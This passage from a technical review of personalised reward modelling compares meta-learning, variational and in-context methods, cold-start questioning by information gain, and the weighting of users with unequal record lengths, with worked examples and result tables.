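The next table compares this with the weight from the earlier hierarchical model when s²/t² = 4. The last column uses the average loss per observation instead of the sum, which removes n from the formula.

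| Observations | Hierarchical model | Three steps, summed loss, α = 0.05 | Three steps, average loss, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Early stopping gives about the right amount of shrinkage for four observations, whether the loss is summed or averaged. With the summed loss, the estimate relies too heavily on a record of twelve observations, while the average loss gives a single observation as much weight as twelve. A developer should therefore use support sets about as long as real users' records, or vary the number of steps with the length of the record.

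Plain MAML also uses the same step size in every direction, so it has no equivalent of the learned covariance that let an answer about annual fees change the estimate for an out-of-state bank. Grant and colleagues point out that a developer can learn a matrix of step sizes along with the starting point, and that this matrix can capture how parameters vary together. They also add a Laplace approximation, because MAML otherwise produces a single estimate for each user with no measure of uncertainty.

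### Reading the examples without further training

Another kind of meta-learning keeps the parameters fixed when a new user arrives. The model takes the user's comparisons as input and learns during training how to use them, so adapting to a new user requires only running the model. The drawback is that the model can use the comparisons only in ways it learned during training, whereas with MAML a developer can take more gradient steps if a user is unlike the training population.

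Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict a user's choice from embeddings of that user's earlier comparisons. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it adapted well to simulated new users.

Variational preference learning (VPL) adds an intermediate step. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that turns a user's comparisons into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers, z. A reward model then takes a draw from that distribution together with the embedding of a prompt and response, and returns a score. Training minimises

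−ln p(choice | z) + KL(distribution of z given the examples, prior)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the user's distribution is from a prior shared by all users. It discourages the encoder from treating a few comparisons as strong evidence.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. In their Pets dataset, two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree on the order of the middle two. In UltraFeedback-P, each user judges responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The results below are for GPT-2, a small language model.

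| Dataset | Types of user | Complete pooling | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs on which users disagree | 2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With only two types of user, a few comparisons can be enough for the encoder to identify a user's type. The gain was much smaller with four types. Poddar and colleagues also removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed or were indifferent, which a pooled model predicts well.

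### When an encoder ignores the examples

The penalty in VPL's training objective can outweigh the benefit of encoding a user. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the encoder gives a user a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The penalty is the divergence between these two distributions, which is 0.82. If knowing the user raises the probability of an actual choice from 0.64 to 0.70, the loss on that choice falls by only 0.09, so the encoding would have to help with about ten such choices to offset the penalty. If training applies the penalty more than about once per ten choices, it can lower the total loss by making the encodings less informative. In the extreme case, every user's encoding matches the prior, so z carries no information about the user and the reward model becomes a pooled model.

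This is called posterior collapse, and *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports it in VPL. The paper also gives a simple test. The developer reverses every choice in a user's record, creating a fictitious user with the opposite preferences, and encodes both records. If the two encodings are the same, the encoder has ignored the choices. In successful training runs on Pets, the means of the two encodings stayed apart.

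Collapse is most likely when individual information improves predictions only slightly, which is also when a developer most needs to know whether the model uses that information. Lowering the weight on the penalty or varying the examples can help. Poddar and colleagues found that, with larger datasets, they had to repeat each training comparison with four or eight different sets of examples from the same user before the encoder became useful.

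Even without such a penalty, a model can ignore the examples if each training user asks about different subjects, because the prompt may reveal enough about the user to make the examples unnecessary. Reversing the choices would detect this too, but the developer should compare the final predictions as well as the encodings, because a reward model can disregard an encoding that changes.

### Training on synthetic users

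Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) puts the examples into a language model's prompt. Singh and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to read several of a user's earlier comparisons and then favour the response that user would choose. The reward for a response depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than before this training. The same model therefore predicts a user's preferences and writes responses for them.

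Real records were too scarce for this training, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million synthetic preferences. Their main dataset has 1,500 personas with different ages, genders and locations. The responses had to be varied, so they first asked a model for several viewpoints on each question and then for an answer from each viewpoint. Combining this method with the use of several language models reduced the average similarity between responses from 0.94 to 0.71.

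The personas' choices also had to be consistent. A short description may not say whether someone eats meat, so a model playing that persona might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a description did not settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description so that the persona would make the same choice in future. The entropy of the choices, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13, which is equivalent to picking the same response about 97 per cent of the time instead of 66 per cent. Real people are much less consistent, so a model trained on these personas may rely too heavily on a real user's few examples.

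The model can also write a description of the user from the examples first, then use that description to write the response. The next table shows how often a language model that had read the persona's description preferred each method's responses to those of the original Llama model.

| Method | Win rate for new personas and questions |
|---|---|
| Original model with examples in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
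| VPL | 67.3% |
| Training on pooled preferences, no examples | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the persona's true description | 90.9% |

Pooled training beat both VPL and prompting with examples, although it used no information about the individual persona. It accounted for more than two thirds of FSPO's improvement over the original model (22.4 of 32.6 points).

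The human study did not include this pooled model. Fifty people each made nine choices, which served as the adaptation examples, and then compared responses to eleven new questions. They preferred FSPO's responses 68.2 per cent of the time over the original model's, and 72.3 per cent over those of a model fine-tuned on the same synthetic responses. Singh and colleagues kept the responses similar in length, format and number of viewpoints, so these features are unlikely to explain the result. But some of the advantage may come simply from training on preferences, as it did with the personas.

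### Strong preferences and response times

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a one-layer transformer, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. For each pair of responses in a user's examples, the model takes the difference between their features and reverses the sign if the user chose the first response. It then averages the results and multiplies the average by a matrix learned in training to estimate the user's weights.

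They prove that for some users the predictions remain wrong however many examples the transformer reads. Suppose paired responses always differ by one unit on a single feature. The average is 0.46 for a user with a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a user with a weight of 4. It cannot exceed 1, even if a user always chooses the preferred response. Multiplying the average by 2.16 gives the correct weight for the first user but only 2.09 for the second. The model therefore predicts that the second user will choose the preferred response 89 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 98 per cent. With several features, the same error can distort the relative weights of strong and weak preferences, and so change which response the model predicts.

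Sun and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of binary choices, but their proof covers a model that must multiply the average by a fixed matrix to get the weights. Logistic regression does not have this restriction. If users follow the Bradley-Terry rule and the comparisons are varied enough, logistic regression recovers the correct weights from the same choices as the record grows.

One remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard model of such decisions, the average choice (scored as 1 or −1) divided by the average response time equals twice the difference in reward between the two options. Without response times, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 92.5 per cent for simulated users like those in training to 69.4 per cent for users from a different distribution. With response times, it fell from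 90.5 to 87.5 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. Adding response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar participants from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent with 16 examples, but only from 58.1 to 60.5 per cent with four. The model's inputs included each participant's own ratings of the foods, so it had detailed information about them before it received any of their choices.

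This would be harder with a chatbot. The theory averages over several people with identical preferences, or in practice over repeated choices by one person, and a sparse record has neither. When a user compares two long responses, reading them may also take up most of the time.

### Meta Reward Modeling

In Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), Cai and colleagues apply MAML to the weights of a reward-feature model, whose shared features they call base functions. The version they tested has only two base functions, so each user has two weights. Adding more made little difference. The inner loop takes one step from a shared starting point and changes only these weights. The outer loop updates the starting point and the base functions.

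The outer loop also gives more importance to hard-to-learn users, meaning those whose query loss is still high after adaptation. It multiplies each user's loss L by

σ((L − τ)/γ)

where σ is the logistic function. The threshold τ is set so that a chosen share of users in the batch lie above it, and γ controls how sharply the multiplier changes around the threshold. Cai and colleagues used batches of two users, a share of one half and γ = 0.5. If the two users have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and τ is halfway between them at 0.7, the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.60.

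Concentrating on the hardest 10 per cent of users gave lower overall accuracy than concentrating on the hardest half, and it didn't help the worst-served users either. A user's loss can be high because their preferences are unusual or because their choices are inconsistent, and the formula treats both cases alike. As written, the loss is also a sum over a user's query pairs, so a user can seem hard to learn just because their record is long.

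Cai and colleagues trained the shared parts on half of the users in PRISM and Reddit TL;DR and kept the other half as unseen users. They split each user's record equally between fitting and testing, which left a typical PRISM participant with about three dialogues for each. The table shows average per-user accuracy, in per cent, over 20 random splits. Skywork-Reward is a pre-trained reward model with two versions, and SynthesizeMe is Ryan and colleagues' method of writing a persona from a user's choices.

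| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | PRISM, overall | TL;DR (100 pairs), seen | TL;DR (100 pairs), unseen | TL;DR (150 pairs), seen | TL;DR (150 pairs), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V1 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-Reward V2 | 60.5 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Complete pooling | 64.3 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 68.2 |
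| GPO | 64.2 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| PAL | 61.7 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 63.1 | 63.0 | 68.1 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, prompting only | 63.9 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| MRM with V1 embeddings | 64.8 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
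| MRM with V2 embeddings | 65.3 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 69.8 |

On PRISM, the fairest comparison is probably between MRM at 64.9 per cent and complete pooling at 64.4 per cent. Cai and colleagues write that most methods used V1 embeddings, without saying which, and the pooled model appears to have been one of them. They report no pooled model with V2 embeddings, so MRM's 65.3 per cent with V2 reflects both meta-learning and a better underlying model. They mark only the V2 results as statistically significant.

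Even the half-point difference is slightly uncertain. There are as many seen users as unseen ones, so the pooled model's overall score should be the average of its scores for the two groups, but it is higher than both. Based on the separate scores, MRM's advantage is 0.5 points for seen users and 0.7 for unseen ones.

LoRe and PAL, which give each user their own weights on shared components, did worse than complete pooling on PRISM. On TL;DR, where unseen users had 50 pairs for fitting, LoRe did better than complete pooling but PAL did not.

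#### What each part contributes

Cai and colleagues removed parts of MRM one at a time. These are the results for unseen PRISM users with V1 embeddings, including average accuracy for the users whose preferences each version predicted worst.

| Version | All users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| Weights fitted separately, without meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% | 51.4% |
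| No emphasis on hard-to-learn users | 64.5% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
| One network in place of the base functions | 63.8% | 37.2% | 42.8% | 52.5% |

Meta-learning added 1.8 points over fitting each user's weights separately. But separate fitting was 1.1 points worse than complete pooling, so most of this gain only made up for the loss from fitting weights to a short record. One would expect this if the learned starting point acts as a population prior.

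Emphasising hard-to-learn users added 0.4 points overall and 0.7 for the worst 10 per cent. Both gains were about the same size as the variation between random splits. Every version predicted its worst 10 per cent of users less accurately than guessing would. However, the test records were short, so the lowest scores would be low by chance even if the model served everyone equally well.

### How much a half-point gain is worth

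A gain of half a percentage point is one more correct prediction per 200 comparisons. Complete pooling had already raised accuracy on PRISM by 4.9 points over the pre-trained V1 model, about nine tenths of the total improvement. Pooled training also produced most of the improvement in Kirk and colleagues' test with returning PRISM participants. A developer with records like these should therefore improve the shared model first.

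The half point may not come from adapting to individuals. Cai and colleagues did not test MRM's starting point without adaptation, so we don't know how good it is as a shared model. Their settings suggest that users' weights may hardly change. The inner loop takes one step with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam's first step normally moves each weight by about the learning rate. So small a change would alter a prediction only if the two responses were nearly tied or the base functions produced very large scores. But accuracy for unseen users rose as they supplied more examples, so adaptation probably has some effect.

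The small gain does not show that PRISM participants have nearly the same preferences. Three dialogues may be too few to reveal the differences, and inconsistent choices limit how accurate any model can be. The average could also hide large gains for a few people. The worst-user figures don't show whether this happened, because the worst 10 per cent may be different people for each method.

Singh and colleagues report a far larger gain on PRISM, with 82.8 per cent for FSPO and 61.7 per cent for pooled training. They do not explain in their brief account how they divided the comparisons between examples and test, which could matter a great deal because many PRISM pairs come from the same set of ratings. If the examples show that a user prefers A to B and B to C, the model can predict A over C without knowing anything about the user's tastes. To rule this out, a developer should keep all the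 pairs from one conversation on the same side of the split.

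## Starting with a user who has no record

A new user has made no comparisons, so a model has nothing to adapt to. The system has to base its first response on other users' records, perhaps adjusted for known attributes such as age. It can then ask a few questions to learn how the user differs from others. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, the pooled model was more accurate with five or fewer answers, but individual weights already helped with ten. The starting estimate therefore still matters after the user has answered a few questions.

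### Before the first choice

The obvious starting point is the population average. A hierarchical Bayesian model already contains it as the mean of its prior, but a developer would have to add it to a method such as PReF, which pulls a new user's weights toward zero.

The individual chatbot that Kirk and colleagues tested uses a generic embedding for any user who has no record. It learned this embedding during training. Each comparison counted twice, once with the embedding of the person who made it and once with the generic embedding, which everyone shared. The generic embedding therefore reflects what people's choices have in common.

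A new product has no earlier users whose choices could be averaged into a prior. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model writes the prior instead. On four datasets with 100 test users each, this prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed one before any of a user's choices were known. A hierarchical model fitted to earlier people's choices was still more accurate. Most of the gap came from the prior's mean, which suggests that the language model misjudged what people want on average. Replacing the prior's covariance with the hierarchical model's changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

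### What attributes add

An attribute such as age can move the starting estimate from the average of all users to the average of similar ones. This helps less when people who share those attributes have very different preferences. In the credit card study described earlier, older customers cared less about low fixed interest on average, but customers of the same age, income and gender still differed widely. By that study's figures, if a bank picked two customers 50 years apart in age but otherwise alike, the older one would care more about low fixed interest about 38 per cent of the time.

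The age difference is real, but a system that applied it to everyone would turn a correct average into a stereotype. It would get more than a third of such pairs the wrong way round, and its errors would repeatedly affect the same people, those who are unlike others of their age.

Demographic information has done little to improve language models' predictions. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used two sizes of Llama 3.1 to predict PRISM participants' choices. Adding demographics to the prompt raised accuracy from 52.0 to 53.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 54.0 to 54.2 for the larger one, gains no bigger than the uncertainty in the figures. In a smaller test with OpenAI's o3, demographics raised accuracy by 0.9 points, while the participant's own written instructions for an AI system raised it by 1.8.

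*ExpertIVS* (2026) suggests that demographics add little once better information is available. Its language models predicted individuals' answers in 12 countries from their demographics and descriptions of their values, and removing the demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.8 to 90.5 per cent. A developer who can ask a new user only one question should therefore ask what they want from the system rather than how old they are.

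In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), giving a language model a person's sociodemographic attributes changed its ranking of the places they might go next but did not make it detectably more accurate, even for people with no recorded movements. This is a weak test of whether attributes help when a user has no record, because accuracy in that case was barely above chance.

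How a model learns an attribute can also matter. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares several cues to a user's age. On one dataset, the difference between users aged 35 to 54 and those aged 55 or over was 0.009 when the user stated their age, but −0.019 when a conversation history conveyed it. Both differences are small, but the change of sign is a reason not to treat either as an age group's preference.

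Kirk and colleagues' returning participants gave an average rating of 52 to a chatbot given only their demographics, compared with about 59 for a chatbot given no information about them. Chatbots with personal information in their prompts wrote shorter replies, which accounts for much of their lower ratings. The result therefore does not prove that including demographics did harm, but it gives no sign that it helped.

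Even a detailed profile leaves much about a user's preferences unknown. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values, wishes for an AI system and conversations with the four chatbots. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite chatbot 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Some of that advantage may come from identifying which chatbot most people liked.

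### Choosing a question that separates likely users

A good question is one that different kinds of user answer differently. Suppose 80 per cent of users want brief responses and 20 per cent want detailed ones. The system shows a new user a short response and a long one, and asks whether the short one is better. Of the users who want brief responses, 90 per cent say "yes", compared with 10 per cent of those who want detailed ones.

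Entropy measures how uncertain the system is about the user's type. It is −Σ p log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of each type. Two equally likely types give 1 bit, a known type gives 0, and an 80 to 20 split gives 0.72. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities after each answer.

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Wants brief responses | Wants detail | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
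| Yes | 74% | 97% | 3% | 0.18 bits |
| No | 26% | 31% | 69% | 0.89 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.89, or about 0.36 bits. The uncertainty started at 0.72 bits, so the question's expected information gain is also about 0.36 bits. A "no" raises the uncertainty to 0.89 bits because it contradicts what was likely at the start. It is still the more useful answer because it changes which response the system should give.

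If both types answer a question alike, the probabilities stay at 80% and 20% and the gain is zero. This includes questions that everyone answers at random. A system that chose the question whose answer it could predict least would choose one of these, because a coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and the answer to the useful question has only 0.83 bits. Information gain avoids this mistake because it measures only what the answer reveals about the user.

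The same calculation shows how a wrong stereotype slows learning. Suppose the system starts with an estimate that only 5 per cent of people in the newcomer's age group want detail, when the true figure is 20 per cent. After one "no", the estimated chance that this user wants detail is 32 per cent instead of 69, so the system continues to give brief responses. A second "no" would raise it to 81 per cent, so users who want detail have to correct the system twice.

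#### Many preferences and few questions

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* tests a method called CAPE on tasks with 15 criteria, such as the level of detail or the use of analogies. The average user cares about only two to four of them. If three matter, five questions chosen at random will ask about one of them on average, and will miss all three about a quarter of the time.

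CAPE chooses questions by information gain and uses each answer to update its predictions for the criteria it has not asked about. With five questions, its responses matched users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a model that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from correlations between preferences in the population. Adapting the questions to earlier answers saved about one further question. All the users were simulated and answered briefly without volunteering anything, so the experiment did not test how real people respond to a series of questions.

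#### PReF's uncertainty-based questions

PReF has continuous weights instead of types, so it chooses the pair of responses for which its predicted score difference could be furthest from the truth. Let d list the differences between the two responses on each reward feature. The uncertainty about a pair is proportional to

√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ

The sum covers the comparisons the user has already made, p is the predicted probability of each choice, β is the strength of the penalty on the weights, and I is the identity matrix. H measures how much information is already available about the weights in each direction.

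Suppose there are two features, length and formality, and β is 1. The user has answered four questions, each comparing two responses that differed by one unit in length and not at all in formality. If each choice was close to even, each answer added 0.25 to the entry for length, which is now 2, while the entry for formality is still 1. The uncertainty is 0.71 for a new pair that differs by one unit only in length and 1 for a pair that differs by one unit only in formality, so the next question should compare responses that differ in formality.

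Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. They also simulated 84 users with two traits each and used a language model to compare PReF's responses with the original model's. PReF's responses won 77 per cent of the time after a user had answered 5 questions, 83 per cent after 10 and 85 per cent after 20. The claim that ten answers are enough comes from simulations like this one.

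In the study with real volunteers, PReF chose every question used to estimate each person's weights, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of questions helped. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in scientific and technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Some preferred the adapted responses almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of features may have missed what those who were nearly indifferent wanted.

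### A newcomer as a mixture of earlier users

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, used information gain to choose questions for real people. They asked 20 participants to judge the same 600 pairs of phone screens designed by language models. On average, two participants agreed on 62 per cent of the pairs.

Their method describes a newcomer by how much they resemble each earlier user:

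1. Give every earlier user equal weight, which makes the starting point a population average.
2. Show the newcomer the pair whose answer should reveal most about which earlier users they resemble.
3. Use Bayes' rule to give more weight to earlier users who would probably have answered the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to eight times.
5. To predict a choice between two new screens, find the 100 most similar pairs in the data and combine the earlier users' judgments of them using these weights.

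Peng and colleagues tested this by treating each participant in turn as the newcomer and the other 19 as earlier users.

| Method | Answers from the newcomer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UIClip, a general model for evaluating screens | 0 | 56.5% |
| Mixture of earlier users | 0 | 61.1% |
| Mixture of earlier users | 8 | 62.1% |
| Collaborative filtering with visual features | 8 | 59.8% |
| UIClip with further training on the answers | 8 | 59.0% |
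| GPT-5.2 with the answers in its prompt | 8 | 56.8% |

With eight answers, the mixture beat UIClip by 5.6 points, but it already led by 4.7 before the first question, so the answers added 0.9. Improving the shared part to predict the majority vote better could add more than the eight answers did, since participants' choices matched the majority about 70 per cent of the time (a figure again slightly inflated by each person's own vote).

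Results were better in an online study of twelve new people, who each answered eight questions and described in writing what they like in an interface. For each of 20 requests, GPT-5.2 used that description to design 16 screens. The mixture model and a language model given the description each picked one of the 16. The mixture model's picks won 60 per cent of their comparisons overall, compared with 51 per cent for the language model's picks and 41 per cent for screens designed without any information about the user.

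Peng and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to the eight answers. But they did not test the mixture model with the equal weights it has before any answers. Participants may have preferred the model's picks mainly because the earlier users' shared taste was a good guide, as it was in the offline test.

### Borrowing from a group of similar users

Zhang and colleagues' method, P-GenRM, uses data from groups of users. Its reward model is a language model that reads three of a user's past choices, describes what the user probably wants for the current prompt, and scores each response against a weighted list of criteria. Zhang and colleagues sorted these descriptions into 50 clusters. They then trained the centre of each cluster further on its members' choices to produce a user prototype.

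P-GenRM matches a new user to the nearest prototype and gets additional scores from the most similar users in that cluster. It averages the scores based on the user's own choices, averages those based on similar users, and adds the two averages. This gives the two sources equal weight, whereas a hierarchical model would rely less on other people as the user's record grew.

The next table shows accuracy on real users' recorded choices, using the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM records that Ryan and colleagues selected. All the methods use the smaller Llama 3.1.

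| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one score | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 scores from the user's own choices | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 4 from the user's own choices, 4 from similar users | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| 32 from the user's own choices | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the user's own choices, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
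| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

With a single score, P-GenRM beat complete pooling by 5.5 points on Arena and 2 on PRISM. Averaging many scores of the same response improved results further, and the prototypes added little to this. With eight scores, taking half from similar users added only 0.1 points on Arena and 0.4 on PRISM, which is within the margin of error. Using similar users' preferences alone did worse than complete pooling.

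P-GenRM also can't help a user who has made no choices, because it needs past choices to find a prototype. Zhang and colleagues trained versions that used one to four past choices and tested them on Arena. Accuracy was 59.8 per cent with one choice, 64.6 with two, 72.7 with three and 72.5 with four. Complete pooling was more accurate than the versions with one or two choices, so a developer should use the pooled model until a user has made three choices.

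### Adding responses that nobody has compared

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from a short record by adding responses without preference labels, taken from a pool shared by all users. The model first learns from the user's own comparisons, then estimates whether that user would like each response in the pool. It keeps the estimates it is confident in, trains on them together with the user's real choices, and repeats the process.

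This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry model does not guarantee. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but the response rejected for the first prompt scores far above the one chosen for the second, so no single threshold could separate liked responses from disliked ones. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average of each pair's scores toward zero. In this example, full centring would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

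Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on simulated users and on real choices from Reddit TL;DR and Chatbot Arena. For 19 unseen Arena users with 12 comparisons each, it predicted their choices correctly 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for complete pooling. With so few users, accuracy varied by 2 to 3 percentage points between runs.

On TL;DR, each unseen annotator had 50 comparisons. Adding the unlabelled responses raised accuracy for these annotators from 69.5 to 70.1 per cent when the training annotators had 100 comparisons each, and left it at 70.3 per cent when they had 150. Without the penalty on average scores, adding the responses lowered accuracy in both cases. Gains should be small, because the added labels are the model's own predictions and contain no new choices by the user. PerSPL needs real comparisons to begin with, so it can only supplement a newcomer's answers.

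### The burden of asking, and when to stop

Every question delays what the user came to do. Peng and colleagues estimate that comparing eight pairs of phone screens takes two to three minutes, and they do not know how many comparisons a user would complete outside a paid study. Comparing long written responses could take much longer.

People seem to accept being asked about their preferences. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the acceptability of different methods on a 100-point scale. Methods that use preferences people state or ratings they give averaged 74.2, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history averaged 52.5. The participants had agreed to return for a second paid study, so they may be more patient than most people.

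Observing what users do is a poor substitute for asking them what they prefer, though it would spare them the questions. Kirk and colleagues recorded which chatbot each participant spoke to first and how much they wrote to each one. These signals identified the same favourite as the participant's explicit judgments in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

CAPE asks a fixed five questions, Peng and colleagues' method asks eight, and the PReF user study asks fifteen. A better rule is to stop when further answers are unlikely to change the response enough to justify the effort. In the example with two types, giving everyone brief responses suits 80 per cent of users, while asking one question and following the answer suits 90 per cent.

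After a "yes", a second question of the same kind cannot change the decision, because even a "no" would only lower the chance that the user wants brief responses back to 80 per cent. After a "no", a second question is worth asking, because another "no" would raise the chance that the user wants detail from 69 to 95 per cent. Asking a second question only after a "no" gives the right kind of response to 95 per cent of users, with an average of 1.26 questions each. This assumes that a user's slips on the two questions are independent.

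A system that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too soon. A user who says "yes" and then "no" twice probably wants detail, but the system would miss this if it stopped after the "yes". It can reduce this risk by continuing to learn from the user's later choices.

The value of a question also depends on how long the user stays. The first question in the example improves the chance of a suitable response by 10 percentage points. That adds about five suitable responses over the next 50, but only 0.3 over the next three. Developers seldom know at the start who will stay, so it makes sense to ask one or two questions at sign-up and spread the rest over later visits. For example, the chatbot could occasionally offer two responses to a prompt the user has written. The user gets an answer they need, and their choice adds a comparison to their record.

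## Training on records of very unequal length

As users return, their records grow at very different rates. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Salakhutdinov and Mnih, 2007) used data from 480,189 Netflix customers, some of whom had rated fewer than 5 films and others more than 10,000. *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Severinski and Salakhutdinov, 2014) reports that the median user of Epinions, a consumer review website, had 3 ratings and the most active had 724.

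A user with a short record may want what most people want, in which case the population prior is accurate before they have made any choices. A heavy user may have rare tastes and have left enough evidence to show them, but their long record can still cause a problem because it also affects the parts of the model that all users share.

### How one user can outweigh a hundred

Suppose one user makes 1,000 comparisons and 100 others make 5 each. The heavy user supplies two thirds of the 1,500 terms in the training loss. If that user picks the longer response 20 per cent of the time and everyone else picks it 70 per cent, complete pooling estimates the probability of picking the longer response at 37 per cent ((200 + 350)/1,500). The model therefore predicts that users prefer the shorter response, which is wrong for 100 of the 101 users.

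Individual weights solve only part of this problem. In a reward-feature model, the heavy user has a separate weight on length, which does not directly change anyone else's. But two thirds of the loss that determines the features still comes from that user. If the model has only a few features, one may represent a distinction that matters only to that user. The features may also work best on the subjects that user asks about.

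### Weighting by comparison, by user or with a cap

The developer can change a user's influence on the shared parts by multiplying the loss on each of that user's comparisons by a factor. A factor of 1 gives every comparison equal weight, while a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons in the user's record, gives every user equal weight. The developer can also let a user's total weight grow with the record up to a cap, such as 20 comparisons.

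The population mean is a simple shared quantity for comparing these choices. Using the same 101 users and the earlier noise variance of 4, the next table gives the standard error of the estimated mean when users are identical and when their true values have a variance, t², of 1. In the capped versions, the developer discards the heavy user's extra comparisons.

| Weighting | Heavy user's share of the weight | Standard error, identical users | Standard error, t² = 1 |
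|---|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 67% | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Cap of 100 | 17% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Cap of 20 | 4% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| By user | 1% | 0.09 | 0.13 |

If users are identical, every comparison is equally informative about the mean. Weighting by user then makes little use of the heavy user's record and roughly triples the variance (the square of the standard error). If users differ, the 1,000 comparisons mostly measure one person, and weighting by comparison makes the standard error five times as large as weighting by user does.

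Weighting by user does worse than weighting by comparison when many records contain a single comparison. Suppose half the users leave one comparison and half leave 25, again with t² = 1. Weighting by user then gives a variance 43 per cent higher than weighting by comparison, because half the total weight goes to users who made only one noisy choice. Capping each user's weight at five comparisons gives a variance 13 per cent lower than weighting by comparison, but only if the developer keeps all 25 comparisons and gives each a fifth of its normal weight. Discarding 20 of them would make the variance higher than with no cap.

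A hierarchical model sets these weights itself. When it estimates the population mean, it gives each user a weight of

1 / (t² + s²/n)

where s² is the noise variance. With s² = 4 and t² = 1, the user with 1,000 comparisons gets a weight of 1.00 and a user with five gets 0.56. If t² is zero, the formula amounts to weighting by comparison. There is no equally simple formula for the features of a neural network, so the developer has to try several caps and compare the accuracy for light and heavy users.

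Letting the model learn how much weight to give each user is riskier. Severinski and Salakhutdinov tested matrix factorization with a separate noise level for each user and item. Variational inference drove some of the weights toward zero and made others extremely large, which lowered the total error by fitting only part of the data well. Restricting the noise factors to between one half and two delayed this overfitting. Sampling avoided it, but the separate noise levels brought no overall gain once the model also used information about which films each person had rated.

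Each user's own weights should reflect the full length of their record, whatever weighting the developer chooses for the shared parts. If the developer divides only the loss by n, the estimate for a user with 1,000 comparisons shrinks as much as if they had made one. In joint training, the developer can avoid this by multiplying the user's loss and the penalty on that user's weights by the same factor. This changes the user's influence on the features but not the best weights for that user.

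### When record length is related to preference

So far, weighting has affected only how precise the estimate is. If heavy and light users want different things, weighting also changes what the developer is estimating. Medical statisticians call such a difference informative cluster size. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the patients in one hospital or, here, the comparisons from one user.

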